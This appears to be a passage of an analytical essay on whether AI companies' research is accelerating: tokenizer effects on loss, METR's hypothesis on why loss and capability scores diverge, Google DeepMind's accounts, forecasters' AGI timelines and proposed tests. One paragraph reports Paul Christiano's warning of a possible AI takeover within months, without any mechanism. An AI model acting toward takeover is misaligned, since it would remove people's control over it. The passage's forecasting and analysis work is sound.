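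A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, may also have skewed the test. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 200. If the old tokenizer divides it into 250 pieces, the loss is 0.80 per piece. If the new one divides it into 225 longer pieces and the model predicts the passage equally well, the loss is 0.89 per piece. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger, but it would not explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

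The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A code-only test also can't show whether models improved as quickly at predicting legal or medical text. A forecaster whose definition of AGI covers nearly all intellectual work should want the curve measured for other subjects too.

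### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Two capability indices, the ECI and METR's own MCI, show no break at the time of OpenAI's break in loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the MCI to track abilities relevant to AI research. If better pretraining makes models more capable, the scores should have risen faster too.

In a note on 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason: models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Suppose that better use of tokens added 12 points to a company's score in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, whereas in 2026 they added 5 and 9. The score rises by 14 points in both years,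 but loss falls much faster in 2026.

Two of OpenAI's models illustrate the first half of this explanation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent industry rate. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's scores with almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

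METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that was less reviewed than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI changed where its progress came from more than it changed its overall pace. The forecast should then follow the capability trend rather than multiply the pace by seven, with some extra probability of faster progress in case both sources start improving quickly at once.

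Limiting development based on loss also has a drawback. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its research. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. That seems to conflict with Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement in an interview published on 29 November.

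Both accounts could be true. If discoveries became harder, Google DeepMind might have slowed from 10 points a year to 7 without AI's help. AI could have added the missing 3, which would make it a major factor even though the curve stayed straight. The interview also came several weeks after the report, when the company had newer models to discuss. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that distinguishes these explanations, so the October index deserves more weight.

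Google DeepMind's index stayed steady despite heavy use of AI, so heavy use does not always produce a visible speed-up. Its researchers may have used AI less effectively than those at Anthropic and OpenAI, or other causes may explain more of the acceleration at those two companies.

### How forecasters responded

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's November assessment. Mowshowitz reported on 18 November that the AI Futures Project had moved its dates much earlier. The group distinguishes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. The date for the second is the better comparison for someone whose definition of AGI covers nearly all intellectual work.

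Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. His reasons included METR's result and AI's progress in mathematics. He also cited spending on coding agents by the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers, which rose over the summer from about $1,000 a day per researcher to over $7,000. That is an increase in an input, and it can't continue for long, because five more doublings would bring it to over $220,000 a day per researcher.

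In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), two researchers disagreed despite having seen the same evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubted that better software alone could keep progress accelerating if chips and data stayed fixed.

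| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50 percent |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20 percent |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research in 2027 | Somewhat under 50 percent |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

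In talks and an interview in November, Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. His warning is about a risk he takes seriously and includes no median date for AGI, so it doesn't belong in the same list. Erdil's two forecasts also show why a median isn't enough. He expects full automation in 2040 but sees a substantial chance of a much earlier intelligence explosion.

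Some sceptical arguments are older than the new measurements, including Naam's and Lambert's, which were both published in September. Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) argues that the competitive culture of AI companies and San Francisco amplifies worries about AI. Those worries can be exaggerated even if the measured speed-up is real, so Lambert's point is a better reason to discount staff anecdotes than to discount benchmark data.

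Many forecasters reacted to the same assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment itself. How much each should update depends on what they believed before. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40 percent chance that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and thought METR's finding was three times as likely if it had as if it had not. The finding raises that chance to 67 percent. If AGI is four years away at the old pace and 2.1 at the new one, the forecaster's average date moves about six months earlier. For someone who already gave a 90 percent chance, the date should move less than two months. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many people should have updated months before on what the companies were saying.

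### What would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to measure how much loss falls in OpenAI's next models. If stored-up research caused the break, loss should fall by about 0.02 over the next six months, the average rate since 2022, rather than by 0.08, the recent rate. A continued fast decline could still come from more compute, so OpenAI would also need to publish how much effective compute came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

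Companies could separate these causes by training small models of a fixed size with each month's new methods. Running chips that had sat unused can't improve these models, so a rising monthly gain would point to faster research. Comparing that gain with growth in experimental compute would show how much of it came from running more trials. Anthropic could publish the result as a ratio without revealing methods it wanted to keep from competitors.

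Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, so it could also compare how many useful experiments its teams complete before and after they get each model. Two weeks is too short to measure a change in finished models, but it may be long enough to measure a change in research. The comparison would be much stronger if randomly chosen teams got access first, because other improvements would reach both groups at the same time.

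None of these tests would directly show that acceleration can sustain itself. In the earlier model of the feedback loop, a loop of strength 0.4 turns each 1 percent gain into about 1.67 percent once all its effects have arrived. Such a loop fades, yet it is enough to raise Anthropic's pace from 1.2 times the old one to twice, as METR's 80 percent implies. If some of the effects have yet to arrive, the loop is stronger than 0.4. The test for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore whether the pace keeps rising with each new model after growth in staff and compute returns to trend.
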